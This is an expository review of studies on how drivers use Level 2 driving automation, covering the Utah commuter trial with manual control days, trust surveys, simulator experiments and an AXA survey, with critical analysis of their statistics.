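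## Six to eight weeks in Utah, with days of manual driving for comparison

The Volvo trials could not show whether drivers did more secondary tasks because of the automation or just saved them for when it was on. To separate these possibilities, Cooper and colleagues told 30 commuters to drive entirely by hand one day a week. Over six to eight weeks, the commuters texted and handled their phones more, but apparently on the manual days too.

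### Thirty commuters and five cars

The 12 women and 18 men were between 18 and 55 years old and had never used a Level 2 system. All of them commuted for at least 20 minutes each way on the interstate highways around Salt Lake City. The researchers lent each person one of five cars:

- 2018 Volvo XC90 (nine people)
- 2017 Tesla Model S (eight)
- 2018 Tesla Model 3 (six)
- 2019 Nissan Rogue (six), though the AAA Foundation's report on the project gives the year as 2018
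- 2018 Cadillac CT6 (one)

The Cadillac warned drivers who took their eyes off the road. The other cars gave a warning when they detected too little force on the steering wheel, though current Teslas also use the cabin camera.

Before the first commute, participants watched a video about their car, practised in a car park and on the road, and completed a long series of test drives with a researcher on board. The AAA Foundation notes that buyers may get much less training. Participants then took the car home and drove it to and from work. They agreed to obey the law and carry no passengers, which ruled out talking to a passenger, an activity that counted as a secondary task in the Virginia Tech videos.

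Each week, the researchers picked a control day at random and told the driver the day before not to use the automation. They moved the control day if it had bad weather that the rest of the week did not. On the other days, they encouraged drivers to use the automation whenever they felt comfortable. Coders then reviewed video of the interstate parts of the commute from the control day and from one ordinary day with similar weather.

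This gave 297 hours of video. On the ordinary days, drivers had the automation on for 124 hours and chose to drive by hand for 37. The other 136 hours came from control days. The researchers excluded 26 of the 317 control-day recordings from the analysis because the driver had used the automation anyway.

Drivers had the automation on for an average of about 21 minutes per ordinary trip. Someone who made two such trips a day, four days a week, would use it for nearly three hours a week. In the first two Volvo groups, the average driver supplied only ten to fourteen minutes of usable Pilot Assist driving in the first two weeks, so the Utah results are better evidence about people who use a Level 2 system routinely.

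The coders watched each video twice. On the first pass, they covered the part of the screen that showed the automation's status with painter's tape and marked everything the driver did. On the second, they removed the tape and marked when the automation was on. Without the tape, a coder who expected automation to make people careless might have judged the same hand movement differently depending on the status icon. Coders could still sometimes guess the status, since a driver who sits for a minute with both hands in his lap is probably not steering. But at least two people coded 388 of the 670 recordings, and they discussed any large disagreements.

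### Why control days are a fairer comparison

Drivers tend to switch the automation off when driving gets harder, so the times they choose to drive by hand are a poor comparison for the times they use it. Cooper and colleagues counted the difficulties present at any given time, such as rain, roadworks, emergency vehicles or traffic slower than 50 mph. Drivers used the automation 73% of the time when there were none, 71% when there was one and 61% when there were two or more.

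A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of a woman's commute is easy and half is hard. She texts 6% of the time on the easy half and 2% on the hard half, whether or not the automation is on. She uses the automation for 80% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half. A researcher filming her would find that she texts 4.7% of the time with the automation on and 3.0% when she chooses to drive by hand. The automation would appear to increase her texting by more than half, though it had no effect. On a control day, when she has to drive both halves by hand, she texts 4.0% of the time.

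The real figures for texting were 4.7% with the automation on, 2.8% when drivers chose to drive manually, and 3.8% on control days. The Utah drivers' choice of when to use the automation could have produced this whole pattern, but that doesn't prove that the automation had no effect.

It is better to compare a control day with a whole ordinary day than with only the automated parts of one, because the control day includes the difficult stretches on which drivers would have switched the automation off. Comparing whole days also accounts for drivers who save their messages for the automated stretches, because moving a task within the day doesn't change the day's total. Someone who knew about the control day in advance could still have put off a call until the day after, but few people can postpone all their messages for a day.

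### What drivers did with the automation on and off

The table gives the average share of time that drivers spent on each behaviour, from the AAA Foundation's report.

| Behaviour | Automation on | Control day | Driver chose to drive by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All secondary tasks added together | 137% | 132% | 118% |
| Listening to the radio or music | 80.3% | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| Texting | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
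| Phone conversation | 10.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% |
| Visual-manual tasks of all kinds | 11.9% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Fidgeting, eating and reaching | 6.9% | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Signs of fatigue | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The first row exceeds 100% because drivers can do two secondary tasks at once, such as following navigation directions while playing music. Much of this activity is listening, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

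Drivers texted more (p = .029), listened to the radio more and did more secondary tasks overall with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with control days, listening to the radio was the only secondary task they did more (p = .025), and Cooper and colleagues do not consider it a significant safety concern. Drivers also showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on control days.

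Combining the two parts of the ordinary days, weighted by their hours, makes the remaining differences even smaller. Drivers spent roughly 11.2% of their ordinary days on visual-manual tasks, compared with 10.9% of their control days. The figures are about 133% and 132% for all secondary tasks added together, and about 4.3% and 3.8% for texting. These are approximate because the averages in the table come from a statistical model, but they give little sign that having the automation available made people do more secondary tasks in total.

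Thirty drivers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The published test for texting implies that the rate with automation could be anywhere from about 0.6 percentage points lower to 2.3 points higher than on control days. On a base of 3.8%, the upper end would be an increase of about 60%. That would still be much smaller than the tripled odds of manipulating a phone in the first Volvo group, but that figure came from a comparison with periods when drivers chose to drive manually.

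The coding rules also left out some distractions. A quick look at a phone or a smartwatch did not count as texting. The coders grouped eating, drinking and grooming with fidgeting rather than with secondary tasks, whereas eating and grooming accounted for the whole rise in the second Volvo group. The Utah drivers did no more of these things with the automation on than on control days, and if anything did less, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .060). Drivers who are forbidden to use the automation may get restless, or may have more reason to shift their hands on the wheel.

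### Changes from week to week

| Week | Drivers | Automation on | Warnings per minute | Texting | Visual-manual tasks | All secondary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 73.5% | 0.21 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 126% |
| 2 | 30 | 76.3% | 0.13 | 4.4% | 9.5% | 124% |
| 3 | 30 | 71.3% | 0.22 | 3.0% | 9.3% | 126% |
| 4 | 28 | 79.1% | 0.23 | 4.2% | 13.6% | 124% |
| 5 | 27 | 74.0% | 0.37 | 4.4% | 11.2% | 127% |
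| 6 | 22 | 65.5% | 0.36 | 4.6% | 9.9% | 138% |
| 7 | 17 | 71.6% | 0.20 | 5.3% | 15.2% | 142% |
| 8 | 12 | 70.0% | 0.26 | 4.9% | 13.9% | 137% |

Drivers used the automation for at least 70% of the time in every week except the sixth, with no reliable trend (F(1,309) = 1.88, p = .17). The time they took to switch it back on after it had gone off also stayed about the same. Use ranged from 25% to 99% between drivers. The average may be higher than among ordinary owners because the researchers had asked drivers to use the automation as much as they comfortably could. Cooper and colleagues mention another naturalistic study, lasting twelve weeks, in which drivers steadily used a Level 2 system for 57% to 63% of their time on highways.

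Warnings became more frequent (F(1,423) = 9.84, p = .002), which Cooper and colleagues read as a sign that drivers had relaxed and were testing the system's limits, as Dunn and colleagues' phase model predicts. But the rate rose to about one warning every three minutes in weeks five and six, then fell back to its starting level in week seven. Some drivers rarely got a warning, while others got several a minute and silenced them by pressing lightly on the wheel. The Model 3 trial showed that drivers can learn to do this without looking up, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of their attention. The coders also usually recorded two warnings for each Tesla sequence, one for the message and one for the flashing light, which gave the Teslas extra weight in the average.

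Texting increased over the weeks (F(1,878) = 10.7, p = .001), but nearly all of the increase came between the first week and the second. Drivers texted for about six seconds of an average 27-minute interstate trip in the first week and for over a minute in the second. The researchers fitted a straight line through the weeks, and a very low first week makes such a line slope upwards even if nothing changes afterwards. A simple line through the eight weekly averages rises by 0.5 percentage points a week. Without the first week it rises by only 0.24, which could easily be chance with so few drivers left at the end. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the first week alone could account for the trend.

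The rise in visual-manual tasks as a whole (F(1,880) = 15.4, p < .001) depends less on the first week. Drivers spent about 9% of the time on them in weeks two and three and 14% to 15% in weeks seven and eight. Leaving out the first week reduces the slope of a straight-line fit by about a quarter, from 1.1 percentage points a week to 0.8. Nearly all of these tasks involved a smartphone. Since texting hardly changed after the second week, drivers must have been doing more of something else with their phones, such as choosing music or dialling.

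The total for all secondary tasks stayed between 124% and 127% for five weeks, then jumped to around 140% just as the number of drivers began to fall. Drivers returned their cars at different times because of scheduling, not dissatisfaction, and the statistical model allows for some people generally doing more while driving than others. Even so, the end of the trend depends on 22, then 17, then 12 drivers, and a busy fortnight at work for two or three of them could have raised the average noticeably.

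### The same rise in manual driving

To find out whether the automation was responsible for the increases, the researchers tested whether secondary tasks rose faster in one kind of driving than in another (an interaction between condition and week). They found no such difference for texting (p = .80), visual-manual tasks (p = .76) or smartphone use (p = .91). The trend for navigation differed between conditions (p = .007), but navigation showed no overall change with either automation or time, and the researchers could not say what the difference meant.

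The table of secondary-task results contains an apparent exception, probably caused by a misplaced decimal point. For all tasks combined, it lists F(1,869) = 1.18 and p = .031, which would be a significant interaction, meaning that the automation changed the trend. With those degrees of freedom, however, an F of 1.18 gives a p-value of about .28, or about .31 with two degrees of freedom, as in the other rows. The AAA Foundation's version repeats the mistake, rounding the p-value to .03 and marking it as significant with a star. The F could be wrong and the p-value right, but the text of both versions reports no interaction for the total.

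The table comparing the conditions has a similar error, listing the same t-value, −5.41, for two different comparisons of total secondary tasks. The averages suggest that the control days differed clearly from manual driving that drivers chose, but by less than that t-value implies.

The evidence for a similar rise in manual driving is therefore indirect. Cooper and colleagues give no separate weekly averages for control days, and a test on 30 people could miss a modest difference between trends. For texting and phone use, however, the difference was not close to statistically significant and was no larger than one would expect by chance.

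### Ease with the car or a habit from the automation

Cooper and colleagues suggest that people became more comfortable doing other things in these particular cars, whether or not they were using the automation. In the first week, participants were being filmed in an unfamiliar university car and had just promised to obey the law. They may have left their phones alone at first and then forgotten about the camera. The near absence of texting in the first week fits this explanation well. So does the rise in fidgeting and eating, since people tend to sit still when they feel watched. Fidgeting and eating rose from 5.2% of the time in the first week to between 8% and 9% in the last three, and the rise was similar in all three conditions.

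As in the Volvo trials, the drivers may also have carried habits over from automated to manual driving. Someone who gets used to reading messages while the car steers might keep reading them on the control day, when they have to steer themselves. Secondary tasks would then rise equally in automated and manual driving, even though the automation had caused the whole increase. Control days can't rule this out, because the same person drives both ways in the same week. They account for differences between easy and hard roads, but they can't show how someone who had never used the automation would behave. To find that out, the researchers would have had to lend some people the same cars for eight weeks with the automation disabled.

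The trends in automated and manual driving did not differ, which counts slightly against a habit carried over from automated driving. Such a habit would probably appear with the automation first and spread to manual driving later, so the automated stretches would show it earlier. The evidence is weak because a habit could spread within days.

The timing doesn't identify the cause either. Trust in ACC took 3.5 hours to stabilize in the Chemnitz road study. The average Utah driver used the automation for nearly three hours a week, and so passed 3.5 hours early in the second week. Texting could therefore have jumped because drivers stopped thinking about the camera or because they stopped worrying about the car.

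### An all-manual control group in Washington

*Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018) describes a driving-simulator experiment at the University of Washington that had a control group, which the Utah study lacked. In the experiment, 48 people completed eight drives of about 20 minutes each on three days within a week. Thirty drove by hand twice, used a lane-keeping system for four drives, and then drove by hand twice more. The 18 people in the control group followed the same schedule but drove by hand throughout.

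The lane-keeping system held the simulated car in the middle of the lane on a two-lane country road, so drivers could stop steering. They still controlled the speed and the distance to the car ahead, so the system was simpler than Level 2. In the second to seventh drives, they also did touchscreen tasks, such as finding a song, setting the temperature or dialling a number spelled out in letters. A small motor taped to the neck vibrated every few seconds, and drivers pressed a button when they felt it. Slower or missed responses meant their minds were busier.

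The control group makes it possible to separate the effect of having used the automation from the effect of practice. The second drive (before any automation) and the seventh (just after it) were both manual and both included the touchscreen tasks. If A is the result for people who used the lane keeping and C the result for those who never did, the carry-over is

(A₇ − A₂) − (C₇ − C₂).

Suppose the control group completes four more tasks in the seventh drive than in the second because they have got used to the screen, while the group that used lane keeping completes six more. Practice then accounts for four of those six tasks, and carry-over for the other two. The Utah study provides only the equivalent of A₇ − A₂.

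Miller concluded that people came to rely on the lane keeping and drove worse when they had to drive without it. As little as 80 minutes of automation can therefore affect the manual driving that follows. Driving deteriorated most among those who said they trusted the system most, but they already had riskier driving habits, so their trust may not have been the reason.

This makes carry-over in Utah more believable, but it doesn't show that people carry over a habit of texting. A driver who has let the car steer for an hour may hold the lane less well afterwards without being more inclined to pick up a phone. Miller's participants also didn't choose whether to do something else while driving. They worked at their own pace, but each new task started ten seconds after they finished the last one. People in a simulator also don't have to worry about crashing or about messages from work.

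Drivers' growing ease with the car needs fewer assumptions than the other explanation for the Utah results, and it accounts for why they sent almost no texts in the first week. Either explanation, or both, could account for the slower rise in other phone use.

### Reaction times and brain waves before and after

Video can't show whether a driver is thinking about something else, so the Utah team also tested the same 30 people on the road before and after their weeks of commuting. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) report the results in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*.

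In each session, participants drove on two highways, once by hand and once with the automation on. Interstate 15 is straight and busy, with five lanes each way, while Interstate 80 winds through the mountains with two or three. Every three to five seconds, a device on the driver's forearm vibrated, and the driver responded by pressing a switch on the index finger against the steering wheel. As in the Washington experiment, the reasoning is that people respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. In a parked car, the average response took 354 milliseconds.

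| Highway and mode | Before the commuting weeks | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms | −12 ms |
| I-15, automation on | 476 ms | 439 ms | −37 ms |
| I-80, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms | −1 ms |
| I-80, automation on | 483 ms | 479 ms | −4 ms |

Before the commuting weeks, drivers responded about 45 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on than when driving manually. McDonnell and colleagues take this to mean that supervising the car took more attention than driving it. After six to eight weeks of practice, the gap had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on the straight highway but had hardly changed on the mountain highway.

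Unlike the changes in secondary tasks, this change was larger with the automation on than in manual driving, so growing familiarity with the car can't explain all of it. Neither can practice at pressing the switch, which should have sped up responses in both modes. About 25 of the 37 milliseconds on I-15 seem to come from experience with the automation itself.

The AAA Foundation's report describes the change as a significant decrease in the attention that drivers paid to the driving task on the simpler highway. They didn't necessarily supervise less well, since people need less effort for a job once they are good at it, and a driver who has learned which bends the car handles badly can relax on the others. Even after practice, drivers responded more slowly on I-15 with the automation on than without it, so by this measure they still gave supervision more attention than manual driving. Reassuringly,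 they also kept up the effort on the road with more curves.

The differences are small. Individual response times varied by more than 200 milliseconds, and the change between sessions was statistically significant partly because the drives included more than 58,000 vibrations. The statistical model allowed each driver a different average response time but not a different reaction to the automation. With only 30 drivers, this can make a result look more certain than it is. Drivers missed few vibrations in any condition, and practice had no reliable effect on the share they caught. A researcher was in the car throughout, so drivers were unlikely to use their spare attention to read messages.

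Electrodes on the scalp recorded two brain rhythms, one at the front of the head that strengthens with mental effort and one at the back that weakens when a person looks at something with interest. Neither differed reliably between manual and automated driving or between the two sessions. These measures can detect large differences, since the rhythm at the back was about four times as strong when people rested with their eyes closed as when they drove. But the rhythm at the front did not reliably distinguish driving from a listening and memory task in a parked car. The recordings make it unlikely that drivers had largely stopped paying attention after six weeks, though they could have missed a lapse as slight as the one in the reaction times.

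## Whether trust explains secondary-task engagement

In the Utah study, the 30 commuters' trust rose over the six to eight weeks, and so did the amount of other activity they reported. This fits a common explanation of distraction in Level 2 cars, that drivers trust the system more as they gain experience and therefore do more secondary tasks. But the commuters who had trusted automation most before the study reported hardly any more distraction at the end than the others did. A larger survey and some simulator studies have found a link between trust and secondary tasks, though it is modest and easy to misread.

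### What the Utah commuters reported

The commuters answered a questionnaire shortly after taking home their cars, which were 2017 to 2019 models, and three more times about two weeks apart. The AAA Foundation gives results for the 20 people who completed all four. They rated their trust from 1 (do not trust at all) to 5 (trust completely), and their agreement with other statements from 1 to 5.

| Question or statement | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 | End | p-value for trend |
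|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.50 | 3.75 | .02 |
| I do more activities unrelated to driving when it is on | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.25 | .02 |
| I am totally focused on the road even when it is on | 3.90 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.10 | .02 |
| I let my thoughts wander when it is on | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3.15 | 3.30 | .87 |
| I am not comfortable using it without monitoring it closely | 3.70 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.30 | .02 |
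| I get bored and sleepy when it is on | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.25 | .93 |

Trust rose by half a point, with no sign of the early levelling-off seen among the ACC drivers in Chemnitz. The first questionnaire came after long training drives, so it may have missed an earlier rise. Drivers did not report fewer surprising malfunctions over time, so their trust grew without any clear change in how well they thought the system worked.

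The drivers also reported doing more things unrelated to driving, yet said they were more focused on the road. Both could be true if they used their phones on empty stretches of road and concentrated harder elsewhere. They may also have grown fond of the cars and become more willing to agree with statements that made their driving look good.

The questionnaires showed no change in mind wandering, so they do not support the claim in the AAA Foundation's executive summary that drivers became increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander. Drivers' discomfort about using the system without close monitoring did fall. In a separate questionnaire at the end of the study, 69% of 29 drivers agreed that their minds tended to wander with the automation on, but they may have felt the same in the first week.

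The researchers tested 16 such trends, and seven had p-values below .05. Chance alone would produce about one, so some attitudes almost certainly changed. However, none of the seven would pass a strict correction for 16 tests, which would require a p-value below about .003.

Even if trust and secondary-task engagement both really rose, that doesn't show that one caused the other. Suppose ten of twenty drivers gain a point of trust, and only the other ten, whose trust stays the same, start texting more. Average trust and average texting would both rise, although no driver who gained trust texted more. A better test would compare each driver's change in trust with their change in secondary-task engagement. The AAA Foundation reports no such comparison.

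### Trust before the first drive

The researchers instead compared drivers' beliefs before they had used a Level 2 car with their reports at the end. They expected people who trusted automation to pay less attention to the road. The table shows how strongly three earlier beliefs correlated with the final reports, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Reported at the end | Trust in automated driving systems | Belief that they are useful | Overall opinion of them |
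|---|---|---|---|
| My mind tended to wander | .00 | .22 | .32 |
| I was able to do more activities unrelated to driving | .07 | .35 | .33 |
| I was comfortable giving up control to the system | .10 | .35 | .30 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, and those for trust were close to zero. People's readiness to trust technology of any kind was no better a predictor, and its correlations with the three statements were all slightly negative.

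The AAA Foundation calls it unexpected that trust did not appear to influence drivers' attention or their evaluations of the system. The evidence is less clear for evaluations than for attention. People with more trust beforehand tended to find the automation safer (a correlation of .31) and more enjoyable (.28), and to feel less anxious (−.30). They were also significantly less likely to say that it took the fun out of driving (−.50). With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed real but moderate effects.

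The near-zero figures for attention are also imprecise. An observed correlation of .07 among 30 people is compatible with a true value from about −.30 to .42. The difference between trust and perceived usefulness may be due to chance.

### A link among 628 regular users

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, analysed answers from 628 people who used Level 2 systems at least monthly. The data appear to come from the survey they first described in 2021, with stricter rules for inclusion. Respondents' cars were no more than four years old in the winter of 2020–21, making them roughly 2016 to 2021 models. The questionnaire described systems that require a hand on the wheel at least periodically, which some current systems do not.

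The researchers used a structural equation model, which combines related questions into a single score for each attitude and then estimates how the scores affect one another. Three statements measured trust in the car, including trust in its speed and distance control and in its lane keeping. Two measured secondary-task engagement, covering whether respondents did other things while the system was on and whether they used it to free up time for other things.

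Trust predicted secondary-task engagement with a standardised coefficient of 0.309 (p < .01). If two respondents felt equally safe in their cars but one's trust was one standard deviation higher, the model would predict a secondary-task score 0.31 standard deviations higher for that person. The coefficient for perceived safety was close to zero (−0.015). Together, trust and perceived safety explained 9% of the variation in secondary-task engagement. The simple correlation between trust and engagement was .18, lower than the coefficient for trust in the model.

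A larger model, which added age, personality, accident history and the car's performance, casts doubt on even this modest result. Its table lists the path from trust to secondary tasks twice, once as 0.309 and once as −0.044, which is practically zero. In the same model, trust and perceived safety explained only 1.3% of the variation in secondary tasks, but with a coefficient of 0.309 they should have explained at least 9%. The correct value is therefore probably −0.044, and the other may be left over from the first model.

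If so, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for more characteristics of the drivers and their cars. But the larger model fits the data poorly. One common index of fit was 0.828, below the 0.90 that Nordhoff and colleagues set as acceptable, so this model alone isn't enough to reject the first model's result. They conclude that trust had a positive effect on secondary-task engagement, without discussing the larger model's conflicting result.

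Trust had a stronger relationship with how often people used the system (0.435 in the first model), so it may have more influence on whether drivers switch the automation on than on what they do afterwards. Drivers who use it for longer have more time to be distracted with it on, even if they pick up their phones no more often per minute. But longer use can't explain the Utah results, because those drivers' use of the automation stayed about the same while their trust rose.

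### Trustful and distrustful drivers in simulators

Simulators let researchers watch what drivers do instead of asking them. *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022) measured 90 people's trust in automated driving by e-mail, then invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting to a simulator. Each spent about half an hour on a simulated French motorway at 130 km/h, with games and internet access on a tablet. The more trusting group did more secondary tasks and watched the road less, and trust rose in both groups.

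The simulated car was at Level 4, so its occupants did not have to supervise it and could not take over. As in the L3Pilot studies, they were allowed to do secondary tasks, so the result may not hold for Level 2 drivers.

The choice of participants also exaggerates the contrast between trustful and distrustful drivers. Manchon and colleagues left out the 50 people whose trust scores fell in the middle, which made a difference easier to find but made its size a poor guide to ordinary drivers. Fourteen of the 20 trustful drivers were men, compared with six of the 20 distrustful ones, so gender may explain some of the difference. One of the nine statements in the trust questionnaire was that the respondent could confidently focus on other activities instead of monitoring the road. People who intended to do so scored higher on trust by definition, though one statement in nine can't account for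 the whole result.

The task in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* was closer to Level 2. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) put 48 people in Dalian, China, in a simulator that drove itself for 30 minutes while a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel played videos. Participants, none of whom had used an automated car before, had to brake whenever a pedestrian appeared. The researchers split them into two groups of 24 based on their answers to a trust questionnaire, and randomly assigned them to watch either variety shows or news.

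The high-trust group looked at the videos for longer (F(1,44) = 5.62, p = .022). Trust accounted for about 12% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.116). The high-trust group also responded to fewer pedestrians within the time limit and took longer to brake. They did not spend significantly less time looking at the road ahead over the whole drive (p = .117). In the first ten minutes, they looked at the road for an average of 253 seconds, compared with 348 in the low-trust group, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .060). By the last ten minutes, the groups no longer differed clearly in how well they responded to pedestrians.

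What was on the screen mattered more than trust. The paper prints the same effect size, 0.116, for trust and for the type of video, but this must be a mistake. For a comparison of two groups here, partial eta squared is

F / (F + 44),

which gives 0.11 for trust (F = 5.62) and 0.19 for the type of video (F = 10.62). Variety shows held people's attention better than news did, whether or not they trusted the car.

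Neither team could assign people to be trusting, so the more trusting participants may also have been bolder or fonder of screens. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing people's trust. Manchon and colleagues cite one by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which people given favourable information about the automation looked at a secondary task for longer at a time than people given information that lowered their trust. This is better evidence that trust affects behaviour, although favourable information may also change behaviour directly, by implying that people need not look up so often.

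### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the Utah study and the larger survey comes from their different sample sizes. If the true correlation between trust and secondary tasks is .18, as in the simple comparison by Nordhoff and colleagues, a study of 30 drivers has only about a one in six chance of finding it statistically significant. Researchers would need about 235 drivers for a four in five chance. Even if trust had a small effect, we would therefore usually expect a result like Utah's. The result does count against a strong effect, since a correlation of .6 is well outside the range compatible with the data.

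The studies also asked about different kinds of trust. The Utah commuters rated automated driving systems in general, before commuting with one. Their answers reflected news reports and advertising as much as what they knew about the car they would drive, and their trust later changed. Nordhoff and colleagues asked owners about their own cars. Neither team measured trust when a driver picked up a phone, which is when it ought to matter most.

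Momentary trust is hard to study because drivers switch the system off when they stop trusting it. In a survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 76% of respondents said they did this. Recordings of driving with the system on therefore contain few moments of low trust. If drivers trust the car nearly all the time it is steering, differences in trust can't explain much of the difference in their behavior.

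When drivers rate both their trust and their distraction in the same sitting, a general tendency to agree with statements can make the two appear related. Embarrassment can also hide a relationship, because a driver who trusts the car and texts may admit only to the trust. Measuring behaviour from video avoids both problems. In Utah, video suggested that secondary tasks also increased in manual driving, which trust in the automation can't easily explain.

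Trust may also result from doing secondary tasks. A driver who looks at a message for four seconds and looks up to find the car still in its lane has some reason to trust it more. After 50 such glances she may trust it a good deal, even if trust didn't lead to the first one. She may also tell herself that the car is reliable to avoid admitting that she is taking a risk.

Repeated measurements could separate the two directions. If T is a driver's trust and S the time spent on secondary tasks, a simple model of the change from one survey to the next is

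Tₙ₊₁ = a × Tₙ + b × Sₙ

Sₙ₊₁ = c × Sₙ + d × Tₙ.

The common account is that trust leads drivers to do more secondary tasks. If so, a driver who trusts the car more than others do in week 2 should do more secondary tasks in week 4 than her earlier behaviour would predict. The effect could also run the other way, with trust growing after drivers do secondary tasks without incident. A one-time survey can't distinguish these effects. The Utah team had both trust ratings and weekly video, but the 20 drivers with complete questionnaires would give only rough estimates.

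### AXA's survey of German motorists

A survey of German motorists published by the insurer AXA in September 2026 seems to contradict the common account. YouGov questioned 2,032 people for it, according to the Italian motoring site MotorBox. Among those who drove at least five days a week, 80% were convinced that driver-assistance systems improve road safety, but only 12% admitted using them to do something else at the wheel. MotorBox calls this the most counterintuitive result.

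Frequent drivers' combination of high confidence and little admitted distraction is less surprising because the full sample showed nearly the same pattern. In the full sample, 77% believed that the systems improve safety, and 19% of men and 7% of women admitted having used them to do other things, which would average 13% if there were equal numbers of men and women. On that assumption, frequent drivers were about one percentage point less likely than average to admit distraction, and they were three points more likely to believe that the systems improve safety. High confidence can therefore go with little admitted distraction, but these figures can't establish whether people who trust the systems more are distracted more.

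Age made a far larger difference. *48 Prozent der jungen Autofahrer nutzen Assistenzsysteme für andere Dinge* (ntv, 2026) reports that 48% of young drivers had used the systems to do other things. MotorBox gives their ages as 18 to 24 and puts the figure for young men at 63%. If trust explained this, young drivers would have to trust the systems much more than older drivers do. They may instead be more attached to their phones, or more willing to admit using them.

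The questions also covered more than Level 2 systems. Driver assistance includes automatic emergency braking, which a person can value without trusting the car to steer. Someone who once ate a sandwich while using adaptive cruise control counts the same as someone who reads messages every morning. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported the survey under the headline *Allt fler missbrukar bilens säkerhetssystem* ("More and more people misuse the car's safety system"), but a single survey can't show an increase.

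An article in the Swiss newspaper Blick, *Fahrassistenten verleiten zu Handy am Steuer*, reports another AXA survey, which compared drivers with and without assistance systems. Among drivers with the systems, 28% said they occasionally looked at a phone while driving, compared with 22% of those without. People with newer cars may differ from others in many ways, so the systems may not have caused the gap. Even if they caused all of it, most of the phone use would remain without them, because the gap is only six percentage points.

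### Boredom, habit and easy traffic

Ten per cent of drivers in the survey reported by Blick said they switched assistance systems on so that they could do other things. These drivers may trust the system enough to do so, but their wish to do something else came first and did not result from that trust. Some of the Virginia Tech owners may likewise have switched the systems on because they wanted to answer a message.

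Boredom could make drivers want to take on secondary tasks, since a driver whose car steers itself has less to do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with too little to occupy them look for stimulation, and their participants' preference for variety shows over news fits this explanation. But the Utah commuters reported little boredom or sleepiness, and no more at the end of the study than at the start, so boredom does not explain why they did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed.

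Boredom may still contribute to secondary-task engagement among drivers who feel it, because few respond by taking back control. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 26% of respondents said they switched the automation off when they became bored and 22% when they became sleepy, compared with 68% when driving was fun. Level 2 systems may therefore be on during the dullest parts of a journey, when drivers would look for something to do in any car.

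Drivers can do secondary tasks out of habit, even if they don't trust the system and aren't bored. A driver who has answered messages at the wheel for years may keep doing so from the first week in a Level 2 car, as some of the Boston drivers in the third Volvo group may have done. Other drivers may have become used to the car itself, as the Utah team suggested.

Easy traffic could make trust and texting rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Drivers have reason to trust the system on a clear, straight road, because it works well there, and they are also freer to do other things. The control days in Utah helped to account for easy traffic in the video results, but the trust surveys had no equivalent. To separate trust from easy traffic, researchers would have to ask drivers how much they trust the car on a particular stretch of road, then compare what drivers with different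 levels of trust do there.

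## When rising trust is justified

Drivers who trust a Level 2 system more each week may be right to do so. Someone who expects the car to drift out of its lane has good reason to trust it more after a month of commuting in which it stays in the lane. But a month of smooth driving justifies less trust than it seems to, and the driver still has to watch closely enough to catch failures they have not yet seen.

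### What a newcomer can learn quickly

Suppose a newcomer thinks her car is equally likely to be poor or good. A poor car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles on average, meaning one that would cause a crash if she did not correct it. A good car makes one every 10,000 miles. The poor car has only a 5% chance of covering 300 miles without such an error, while the good car has a 97% chance. If she sees none in her first 300 miles, the probability that her car is good is

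0.97 / (0.97 + 0.05) = 0.95.

A driver who began 50% sure of the system should now be 95% sure. If she stayed as wary as she was on the first day, her trust would be less well calibrated.

Once drivers are almost certain of a belief, further miles can add little to their confidence. Trust among the ACC drivers in Chemnitz rose quickly and then levelled off, roughly as one would expect of people learning in this way, but the shape of the curve doesn't show that their trust settled at the right level. The Utah commuters' trust also rose, but nobody measured how often their cars would have crashed without them, so the rise could have been too large, too small or about right.

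### How much monitoring is enough

Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a machine too little because it usually works. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, they write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In their view, operators are complacent only if they monitor a system less than its reliability requires, so researchers first have to work out how much monitoring it requires. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as is reasonable will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails.

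This standard allows people to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* casts doubt on even that. It models the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable scored worse on monitoring.

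Reliability might matter less than it seems, because a more reliable car gives the driver no more time to react when it does fail. If a car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane and starts to drift sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line in 1.6 seconds, whether this happens once a week or once a year. Better reliability does make it less likely that any one glance at a phone will end badly.

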